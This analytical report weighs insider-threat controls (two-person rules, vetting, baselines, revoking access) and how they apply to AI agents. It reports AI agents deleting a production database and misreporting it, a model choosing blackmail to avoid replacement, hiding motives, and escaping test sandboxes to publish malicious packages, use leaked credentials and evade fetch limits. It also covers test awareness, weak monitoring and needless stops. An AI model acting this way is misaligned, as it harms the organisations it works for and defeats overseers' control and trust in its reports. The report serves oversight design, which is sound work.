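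| Removal of access | AC-3(8) | The system withdraws access when a person's status changes |
| Break-glass access | AC-3(10) | Certain roles can override access controls in defined conditions, and the system records it |

The description of AC-5 follows an older text in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation Of Duties*, and the description of AU-9(5) comes from Tenable's *Dual Authorization*.

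An organisation can comply with some of these controls while changing very little. Under AC-3(2), for example, it chooses which commands need two people, so it could require two people to delete a database but let one person empty every table in it. Under AC-3(8), it sets when revoked access ends. NIST notes that some systems keep allowing access to a file or program until the user next opens it, and asks organisations that need to remove access immediately to find another way to do so.

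The two-person rule can delay the response to an emergency. Under an older version of AC-3(2), reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, organisations did not require two people when public or environmental safety depended on an immediate response. Under the current version, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, they instead consider the risk of requiring a second person in such cases. Most website or banking app outages don't threaten anyone's safety, so neither version is much help to an on-call engineer.

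AC-3(10) is more useful to that engineer. It allows break-glass access, which skips normal approval in an emergency but leaves a record for later review. NIST intends it for threats to human life and for events that threaten an organisation's ability to carry out its critical work, which would include a serious outage. A malicious administrator can use break-glass access too. The record makes them easier to catch but does not restore what they delete.

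### When insiders work together

The current version of AC-3(2) also suggests rotating the people who approve each other's actions, to make collusion harder. Gardner and colleagues argue that people are less likely to do harm if they need a colleague's help. They give no figure for this reduction, and their cases include insiders who got a lot of help.

At a department of motor vehicles, a clerk and three accomplices issued more than 1,000 fraudulent driving licences over five years, for $800 to $1,600 each. One insider took the money in the car park and another processed the application indoors. A manager in a tax office issued more than 200 fraudulent cheques over 18 years with at least nine accomplices, some of them outsiders. She had helped design the office's new computer system and had persuaded her superiors to leave her department out of it. The scheme ended when a bank teller questioned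 a cheque for more than $400,000.

Security responders have colluded as well. Angelo Martino worked for a cyberattack response company, where he negotiated with ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files or steal its data and demand payment. According to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced to Prison*, the BlackCat gang paid him for confidential information about his clients' negotiating positions so that it could extract the largest possible ransoms. He did this to five victims, beginning in April 2023. In July 2026 a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison.

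Martino needed his access to do his job, as an administrator does. A negotiator can hardly bargain without knowing something about what the client is prepared to pay. His employer could have told him only the next offer to make and given the client's upper limit only to a colleague. That would have slowed the negotiation, and he could still have passed on whatever he was told.

Adding a second negotiator might not have helped. Martino also carried out his own ransomware attacks with Ryan Goldberg, who managed incident response at a different company, Sygnia, and Kevin Martin, who joined Martino's employer after the conspiracy had begun. CyberScoop reports that Martin was also a ransomware negotiator, so a rule that put two negotiators on every case could have paired him with Martino.

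The three men's own attacks differed from Martino's leaks. According to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims*, one victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin. The gang's administrators were due 20% of any ransom, and the men split the remaining 80% three ways, or about $320,000 each. Martin and Goldberg each received four years in prison. The department emphasises their skills and experience, and does not describe them using their employers' systems for these attacks. Controls on workplace access can do little about an employee who breaks into other companies in their spare time.

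Simple arithmetic shows how much the two-person rule depends on the second person. Suppose each administrator has a chance *p* of turning malicious in a given year, independently of the others. Let *c* be the chance that a malicious administrator can get an honest colleague to approve a harmful action, through bribery, through deception or because the colleague approves requests without reading them.

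Suppose each administrator has an independent probability *p* of turning malicious. A company with one administrator then has a risk of *p*. If it hires a second and requires both to approve each critical action, harm can happen if both turn malicious, or if one does and gets the other's approval. If *c* is the probability of getting that approval, the risk is *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*c*.

With an invented *p* of 1%, the risk falls from 1% to 0.01% if honest colleagues never approve anything harmful. If they approve harmful actions one time in five, the risk is about 0.4%, which is still an improvement but 40 times higher than if they never did. The break-even point is *c* = ½, whatever the value of *p*. Above that, the company would be safer with a single administrator, because the second is another person who might turn malicious and doesn't provide much of a check.

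Hiring a second administrator and letting each act alone is the worst arrangement, because it nearly doubles the risk, to 1.99%. Companies often do this for good reasons, such as covering nights and holidays. Assuming that the two administrators' risks are independent also makes the two-person rule look safer than it is. The Akhter brothers, for example, had a criminal record together before either joined the company.

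### How good is the evidence?

The institute's large collection of case studies includes only cases in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. This makes the facts more dependable than those from an anonymous survey, but it leaves out insiders whom nobody caught and people whom a two-person rule deterred. The collection therefore cannot show how much less often harm occurs at organisations that follow the practices.

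Gardner and colleagues are usually cautious about claiming that controls would have stopped an insider. They write that proper controls might have led to earlier detection in the cases of the logic bomb and the administrator who created a second account, or even stopped the insiders. They are more confident that their controls would have stopped the trader from altering the source code. Case files can also lack the details that matter most for monitoring. The institute examined 50 cases of stolen intellectual property, and only six contained clear information about how the insider had hidden their actions.

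Measuring the effect of the two-person rule would require a different kind of study. Researchers could compare similar organisations with and without the rule, or ask trusted staff to attempt harmless sabotage and count how many attempts get past a colleague. The second design would give an estimate of *c*, which researchers cannot get from a collection of convictions.

The institute reports that insider misbehaviour tends to be less common in organisations whose staff feel more supported. Good treatment may prevent harm, but well-run organisations may simply be better at both supporting staff and preventing misbehaviour.

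A government audit provides evidence about whether a highly motivated organisation can put these practices into effect. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor with a system administrator's access, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the agency's systems. The agency responded with 40 security measures and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34.

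*NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), a Defense Department Inspector General audit that Congress requested, examined seven privileged-access measures that the auditors considered especially important. They visited four sites not chosen at random, read policies, interviewed staff and tried to open server racks.

They found that the NSA had fully carried out two of the seven measures. It had sorted administrators into tiers with different levels of access, and it had assessed how many it had and removed access from those who did not need it. It had partly carried out two more: a two-person rule for entering data centres and machine rooms, and a second authentication step for administrators. It had not effectively carried out the other three: monitoring privileged users with software, reducing the number of those users, and reducing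 the number of people allowed to move data on removable media.

The two-person rule had gaps. At three of the four sites, the auditors saw unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment, and the agency had no guidance on managing keys. The rule applied to entering rooms, which an administrator working over the network does not need to do. Controlling that administrator depended more on the second authentication step and the monitoring, neither of which was complete.

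The attempt to reduce the number of privileged users went worse. Before the leak, the agency did not know how many it had. It kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which it could no longer produce for the auditors. In the summer of 2013, it withdrew access from some of these users and made them reapply, then reported a reduction. According to the Defense Department Inspector General, the number rose steadily once people began to re-enrol.

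The count of people allowed to move data on removable media had a similar history. The manually kept list of these people had become corrupted in the months before the leak, so the agency estimated the original number and invited everyone to reapply. It received fewer applications than its estimate and declared the measure complete. Over the next 12 months, the number of approved people rose.

An NSA official told the auditors that the agency had focused more on acting than on assessing specific risks and planning for them. In its formal reply, the agency said no single measure could remove the insider threat and that its layers of defence had significantly reduced it. The inspector general agreed that nobody can eliminate insider risk but said the NSA could have done more.

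The audit tested whether the measures were in place, but not whether an administrator could still get documents out. The unlocked racks are therefore evidence that the agency did not fully carry out the two-person rule, but they don't show whether the rule itself works. They also suggest that an organisation should check its own controls before relying on them, since the NSA had money, expertise and an unusually strong reason to get this right.

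## Which of those practices carry over to AI agents?

An AI agent with a database administrator's access can delete the same tables as the administrator, so an organisation might hope to supervise both in the same way. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes a human insider as a person who breaks an organisation's trust by acting in ways that could do harm, and says the description fits AI if "entity" replaces "person". Martin used to head the British government centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They expect some personnel security methods to work on AI systems by analogy, but say the evidence for many of these methods is limited even for people.

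Research on AI control, which aims to keep deployments safe even if the model is not aligned, starts from a similar comparison between agents and employees. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026) points out that both need deep access to do their work, so restricting access cannot remove the risk. Safety should therefore not depend on the model being trustworthy.

### The case for treating models as insiders

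*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum by Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), urges the US government to treat the models it uses for sensitive work as insider risks. They wrote it for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the AI Policy Network, an American advocacy group.

In the memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the insider risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Models now run with authorised access on classified military networks, and GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, has more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have also tried to leak information, blackmail people, sabotage tasks and secretly gain access to restricted tools. Ordinary mistakes count too, because insider risk includes accidents.

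Most official definitions of an insider refer to "a person" or "personnel", so existing programmes may not cover models. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a revised guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. Its new material on AI concerns people who use AI to deceive employees, and SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that the guide does not cover AI agents as insiders.

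Pistillo and colleagues want the government to test models adversarially in the settings where they will be used, monitor them continuously, and keep strengthening the controls that limit harm when testing and monitoring fail. They also want it to decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access. These proposals adapt measures designed for people, some of which carry over to AI much better than others.

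### Vetting

Vetting carries over, but in a very different form. In *Control & Computer Security*, a fireside chat with Buck Shlegeris, retired FBI agent Steve Kelly says that an American clearance investigation may go back to the age of 18 and include interviews with neighbours. A model has no such past, but Martin and Mercer suggest treating the document that describes its purpose and test results as its CV. A body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could also keep a record of misconduct by AI systems. Personality tests look less promising. In people, traits such as narcissism go with a slightly higher risk of harmful behaviour, but research on the personality of models has given patchy results.

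An organisation can test a model far more thoroughly than a person. Kelly says it would be highly unusual to pick an employee at random and try to get them to sell secrets, because investigators need grounds for suspicion and must avoid entrapment. Stings are also expensive. Testers can put a model in the same tempting situation thousands of times before giving it any access, and the results apply to every copy. Shlegeris compares a model to an employee who lives for a million years, which would justify spending 1,000 years of staff time on them.

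Even thousands of tests leave some risk at the scale on which agents work. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests, the testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 such situations. If an organisation's agents meet 10,000 such situations a day, they could still fail almost ten times a day.

That estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way at work as in tests. Anthropic has found signs in some test runs that the model recognised it was being tested, and says that simulated deployments are never perfect replicas of real ones. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that no test before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat", but this follows from its definition of such an agent as one that misbehaves only in deployment. The survey doesn't establish how many misaligned models would pass tests.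 Tests can still find models that are careless or overeager.

An organisation also has to repeat its vetting whenever the model changes, because installing a new version in effect replaces the employee and leaves the access in place. Martin and Mercer warn of added risk if upgrades get less scrutiny than the original model.

### Probation

Probation carries over almost unchanged. A new administrator might handle small repairs before touching the main database. Similarly, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting an agent with limited access and autonomy, extending both in stages, and taking them back after failures.

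Running many copies speeds this up, but not in proportion to their number. A thousand copies can do about four working years of tasks in a day, but they all work under that day's conditions, which probably won't include a regional traffic peak or a failed logging service.

A good record is also weaker evidence when the stakes change. If an agent has had only read access, its record can't show whether it would delete the wrong table. Martin and Mercer add that people may trust a usually accurate system too much and miss one very damaging falsehood. Most known human insiders turned against their organizations after joining, and an agent can change after probation too. For example, well-meaning developers may gradually edit its instructions, or an attacker may interfere with it.

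### Dismissal and prosecution

Deterrence by dismissal or prosecution does not carry over. It matters a good deal with people, and the US government's National Insider Threat Task Force lists deterring insider threats first in its mission, before detecting and mitigating them. An administrator considering wiping a server risks losing a salary, a career and possibly years of freedom, but an agent has none of these to lose. Martin and Mercer write that it is unclear whether anyone can hold an AI system meaningfully accountable.

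Threatening to replace the model is not an obvious substitute. Martin and Mercer cite a contrived test in which a model, forced to choose between accepting its replacement and blackmailing its user, chose blackmail. They propose instead deterring outside attackers by convincing them that the organisation will catch any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider. That could reduce hijackings, but it can't prevent honest mistakes.

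An organisation can still hold people responsible for what an agent does. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends policies that define who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. That accountability gives managers a reason to install safeguards, but it doesn't motivate the agent to behave differently.

Losing deterrence also weakens other practices, such as logging. Logs discourage staff from misusing their access because staff know somebody may read them. With agents, an organisation can count on logs only to detect and investigate harm. Case files on human insiders cannot show how large this loss is.

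### Colleagues who report concerns

Reports from colleagues work less well for AI agents. A colleague found the logic bomb at the prescription company, and people who work together may also notice resentment or money trouble, signs that an agent doesn't show. Martin and Mercer say that personnel security specialists still struggle to find reliable predictors of insider risk in people, and that knowing what to look for in AI is even harder.

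Engineers can still report an agent's odd behaviour, and may do so more readily than they would report a friend's. But they have to see the behaviour first, and people see less of the work as agents take over more of it. Martin and Mercer suggest that models from different vendors could check each other's outputs, much as human colleagues notice each other's misconduct. Using different vendors matters because copies of one model may share a fault and so fail to detect it in each other.

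### Behavioural baselines

Baselines carry over with changes, and the records behind them can be much more complete. An agent acts only through software, so an organisation can in principle record everything the agent does. But the Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent's tools may act outside the monitored system, and that the agent may start other agents that operators can't see. The logs can also become so long and repetitive that useful information is hard to find.

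Some agents have a narrower range of normal behaviour than any employee. If an agent's only job is to delete old customer records, even one attempt to open payroll records is suspicious. A general troubleshooting agent is harder to judge, because its work varies and it can respond differently to the same instruction. Upgrading the model may also change the agent's behaviour suddenly, in which case the organisation needs a new baseline.

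Comparing workers with their peers might have exposed the mortgage analyst, but it works poorly for agents that are copies of the same model, because a fault they all share looks normal. It can still identify one copy that an attacker has hijacked, unless the attacker has hijacked the others too.

Agents also act faster than people can watch. Muneeb Akhter's deletions took almost an hour, while the agent at PocketOS took nine seconds. An analyst who opened an alert a minute later could have investigated the deletion but not stopped it. A program can compare an action with the baseline quickly enough, but it prevents harm only if it can also stop the agent.

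### The two-person rule

The two-person rule carries over if the second party is a person who reads the request. One drawback is smaller with agents, because they do not take offence at supervision as an administrator might. But the person has to keep up with the agent, and someone who receives a request every minute will probably stop reading carefully.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring human approval only for high-stakes actions, which should also need the agreement of several agents. For moderate-stakes actions, they recommend approval by several agents alone.

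Agents alone probably can't provide the protection that the two-person rule is meant to give. Two human administrators seldom make the same mistake at the same time, and a malicious one has to bribe or deceive the other. Two copies of one model have had the same training, so they may approve each other's errors without any collusion. The second copy may catch a random error that it doesn't repeat, but if the fault comes from training, the company may be little safer than it would be with a single administrator. Models from different vendors should have fewer faults in common, but the company would have to measure how many they still share.

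### Removal of access

Removing access carries over easily to AI agents, at least technically, because an organisation can withdraw an agent's credentials without recovering a laptop or holding a meeting. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a register of approved agents and keys, refusing access to any that aren't on it, and automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

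The organisation also has to cut off any other agent that received permissions from the first one. Otherwise it repeats the mistake of the company that disconnected Sohaib Akhter but not his brother. This is why the agencies say that an agent should delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

It is harder to decide which AI agents to remove than which employees. If one of 100 human administrators comes under suspicion, the employer can suspend that person and lose 1% of the team. If 100 agents run on the same model and one does something alarming, all of them may have the same fault, and Shlegeris observes that it is hard to fire everybody at once.

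The right response depends on the cause. A planted instruction may have hijacked only the agent that read it, whereas a fault from training affects every copy. Anthropic says a model that fails to recognise a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and goes ahead. The cause may take time to establish. Rex Booth, SailPoint's head of information security, told SecureWorld that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is very difficult to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account.

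While investigators work, the organisation could restrict every copy to read access. According to Shlegeris, the FBI similarly moved Robert Hanssen, an employee who spied for Moscow, to a job without access to sensitive information before arresting him. An organisation that restricts all its agents at once needs enough engineers, or a second model, to take over the repairs.

### Are the two risks "functionally indistinguishable"?

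Pistillo and colleagues are right that a model can do the same damage as a human insider. Customers lose the same records whether a person or a model deletes the database, and insider risk has always included harm done without bad intent. These are good reasons to include models in insider-risk programmes.

Treating models exactly like staff would be a poor way to design these programmes. Such a programme would rely on a fear of prison that models have no reason to feel, let one copy of a model approve another's actions, and suspend single copies for faults that all of them share. It would also give up the chance to test each model thousands of times. The memorandum's first recommendation, adversarial testing, depends on this difference, since an employer could rarely test its staff that way. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest that the risk from models may be higher at present, because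 the existing programmes deal only with people.

Convictions establish what human insiders did, while much of the evidence about misaligned models comes from experiments. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in adversarial tests may not misbehave in deployment, though they cite occasional anomalies in real use.

An AI agent's motives are also harder to infer than a person's. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a model received an insider tip about a stock and traded on it, even though it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It then hid its reason from its manager. In a person this would be plain dishonesty. Martin and Mercer think the model's behaviour can be explained without a human-like intent to deceive. In their account, the model pursued its goal of making money and did not infer from management's disapproval that it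 should hold back.

By contrast, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* calls the analogy with human insiders "precise". It argues that the most dangerous human insiders have sincerely adopted a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals, as a badly trained model might. Martin and Mercer, however, think that insiders can do the most harm when a hostile state or criminal group recruits and directs them.

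The survey's view suggests that an organisation should look mainly for faults from training, while Martin and Mercer's suggests that it should look mainly for attackers who take over an agent. Research on people cannot settle which danger is greater in models, and Martin and Mercer note that there is not yet a comparable body of knowledge about how AI systems behave.

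## How much can rest on the model's own alignment?

Alignment is the only safeguard present in every decision an agent makes. A permission rule applies when the agent requests an operation, and a reviewer sees only what the system sends for review. The model makes the other choices, such as which log to read, whether an odd result matters, whether to retry after a refusal and what to tell the engineer afterwards. Some of these choices come up in situations no designer foresaw. When the logging service failed partway through the safety checks at Microsoft, no rule or approval covered the next step, and only the agent could have stopped the shutdown.

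Any organisation that gives an agent a dangerous permission relies to some extent on the model's alignment. How much it can rely on this depends on how often the model makes bad decisions, and on whether anyone can measure that rate before an accident.

### What these jobs require of a model

An agent in one of these jobs should stop when it cannot complete a safety check, even if many earlier shutdowns went well. It should also ask when its authority is unclear, since the user who said "cancel my job" could have named the job in a few seconds.

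Even a careful agent will make mistakes, so it should report them promptly and accurately. An administrator who learns within a minute that a migration ran against production can stop other programs from writing to the damaged tables. Anthropic has published case studies of agents altering records and hiding a code change, either of which would delay a repair.

The agent should also leave alone any credential it happens to find. The agent at PocketOS did not do this, and Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026, did not either. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials.

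A model can also be too cautious. During an outage, an agent that stops whenever a chart fails to load leaves customers without service. A good test therefore counts needless stops as well as harmful actions, because otherwise an agent that refused all work would get a perfect score.

### The Replit deletion

An accident in July 2025 shows what can happen when an instruction is the only protection. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which hosts and runs its customers' software. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, but the agent ran a command that erased his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. By Lemkin's account on X, the agent then told him a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one anyway and it worked.

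The agent acted without authority, did not ask, and gave a false report of the damage. It also wrote that it had "panicked", which is no better evidence about the cause than the PocketOS agent's confession. The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, so nothing enforced it except the model's own obedience. Replit responded by separating test databases from production ones and adding a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. Both measures make the customer less dependent on the model's obedience.

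The case shows one way an agent can fail, but models have changed a great deal since then, so an organisation can't use it to estimate how often current models fail that way.

### What the system cards report

Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's scores on destructive behaviour improved sharply up to April 2026. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, gives that model a total failure rate of 0.8% on one test, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the final version attempted something destructive in 0.3% of cases, citing the part of the card on destructive actions in production.

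Results were much worse in a harder test in Claude Code. The test used prefilling, in which testers write the beginning of the model's work and the model continues it, so the model may have to abandon a course of action it did not choose. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18–25% of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 40–48%.

Progress since April has been less even. In June, Anthropic rated a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, as slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview, but better aligned than nearly all of Anthropic's earlier models and than other developers' models. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and researchers found signs in its internal activity that it represented these actions as transgressive while it took them. Teaching such a model which actions are harmful would probably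 not be enough, because it appears to have that information already.

The system cards for two later models are mostly reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties.

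Anthropic also reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 caught unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked, and that in those cases the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a separate goal. However, an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not meant to reach. Anthropic found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, which is a drawback in an agent that has to report its own mistakes.

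### When models entered real systems

Mythos 5's good scores in June were a poor guide to what it would do in some unusual tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. Each model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the testing partner had misconfigured the environment and left a connection open.

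Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. A document in the exercise described a user who regularly installed a software package that did not yet exist. The model created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It took more than a thousand actions to register an account, including looking for a phone number and briefly trying to get money to pay for one. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

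In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In July, Anthropic concluded from this that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were fictional. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's statements.

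Several experiments led to this change. In one, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run without the earlier history. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably indicated a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled its evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise a real system but rarely did so once it had committed to a plan.

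The researchers also reran the model from the moment when it was about to commit to the malicious package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns with or without the evidence.

Blunt statements worked better. When the researchers inserted a line stating that a host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. When they reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since. This is a problem for on-call work, because an engineer may state the limits once, at the start, and the agent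 may then work for hours. An organisation could have its software repeat the limits before each dangerous action, but the model still failed to stop in 10% of reruns with an immediate reminder, so reminders are a weak safeguard on their own.

The incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 is closer to ordinary administration. The model correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target and could be reached over the network. The model then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An agent makes the same error when it deletes the wrong database because its name is similar to that of the right one. However, Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

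An unreleased research model seemed to do better. It stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's July description of this as "the behavior we most want to see". When researchers later reran the model from the same part of the transcript, it carried on attacking in most cases. The good outcome may therefore have been luck, and a single run, good or bad, is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

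Anthropic gives reasons not to expect the same conduct in ordinary use. The models had been told to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards that protect released versions. They stuck to the exercise and did not try to hide what they did. These are good reasons not to apply the failure rates to a company's database agent. But the two underlying faults Anthropic identified, biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a task, are not specific to hacking. In a simulated business, another model, Claude Fable 5, described price-fixing as unethical but then justified it to itself and fixed prices.

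### Is the trend good enough?

Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation to test whether its newer models would do the same thing. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. As in the earlier tests, the improvement is large, but the rate is still far too high for an agent with write access.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
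|---|---|---|
| Reckless behaviour, total failures | Opus 4.5: 25.0% | Mythos Preview: 0.8% |
| Destructive actions in Claude Code, with prefilling | Opus 4.6: 40–48% | Mythos Preview: 18–25% |
| Simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident | Mythos 5: about 80% | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |

The rows use different tests, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Mythos 5 came out after Mythos Preview, so the table does not show a steady fall.

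Anthropic searched the model's training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. However, adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not trained on. This is encouraging because it suggests developers can reduce the fault without knowing exactly where it came from.

*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* suggests that better average behaviour may not mean less risk. Organisations give more capable models more autonomy and more important work, so the failures that remain can do more damage. If a model fails half as often but each failure does twice the harm, the expected harm is unchanged.

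### More unsanctioned actions

The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in its own tests of Mythos 5, for which it had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. As before, though, the model was trying to break into something and had its cyber safeguards switched off.

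XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that one of the model's methods was to use fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The two-person rule depends on how often an honest colleague approves something harmful, and an agent that can pose as several people asking for the same change may raise that rate.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four categories of less serious cases from the company's own tests and everyday use of Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its tool for fetching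 web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world effect. They are still useful evidence because most began with the kind of obstacle that agents constantly meet in operations work. A restriction blocked something the agent needed, and the agent found another way instead of stopping. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Claude reused access tokens, as the agent at PocketOS had done. The cases also involved a form containing a tip to the police that Claude had made up.

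Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. That was sensible for a laboratory, but a company can't cut its reliability agent off from production.

### Anthropic's "low" risk rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. The assessment covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall.

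Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, and considers it very unlikely that a severe, unknown misalignment affects a model's behaviour in all situations. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, so Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low and that its other safeguards would probably contain it.

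Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the assessment for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

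Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

If METR is right about the reason, the low rating should not much reassure a company whose agent has write access. Causing a catastrophe while evading an AI developer's defences would take great skill, which a model may well lack. But limited capability would not stop a model from deleting a customer database, which takes one command that models could already write in 2025. The rating was not meant to cover such a loss anyway, because it is not the kind of catastrophe Anthropic was assessing.

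Limited capability is also a temporary protection. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the capabilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### How much a clean record proves

An agent that takes no harmful action in *n* tests may still take one on rare occasions. If the tests are independent and the agent fails each with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

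To find the highest plausible rate, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 3,000 clean tests, this gives the earlier figure of 1 in 1,000.

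A company that wants to bound an agent's failure rate at 1 in 100,000 writes needs 300,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the agent might fail ten times in a million writes, which would be a nuisance if each failure caused a needless restart but could ruin the company if each erased a database.

Even an agent with a true failure rate of one in a million, ten times better than the target, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. After one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need roughly 474,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to reach the same target.

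Current evidence falls far short of this standard. A failure rate of 0.8% means 8,000 failures in a million similar situations. The monitoring figure for Mythos 5.1 is much lower, but "fewer than 0.01%" could still mean nearly 100 unwanted actions in a million completions. That figure also includes only the actions that monitors caught, and most completions probably gave the model no opportunity to do serious damage.

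Running 300,000 trials is feasible, because copies of an agent can work in parallel. Making the trials different enough is much harder. Suppose testers write 300 scenarios and run each one 1,000 times. If the model's fault shows up only in certain situations, the repetitions add very little, so the useful sample is closer to 300 than to 300,000, and the bound is about 1%. To show that the agent almost never meets a situation it handles badly, a company would need to test it in hundreds of thousands of different situations that resemble the company's own work.

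If an action is easy to undo, a company may still reasonably rely on the model's alignment, accepting a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and letting the agent work without asking for approval. No published test result comes close to justifying reliance on the model alone for irreversible actions.

### Why tests may not match the job

The 3/*n* bound applies only if the trials resemble the situations the agent will meet at work, in roughly the same proportions. Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5 did not meet this condition. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted systems. It has since added one and says other gaps probably remain.

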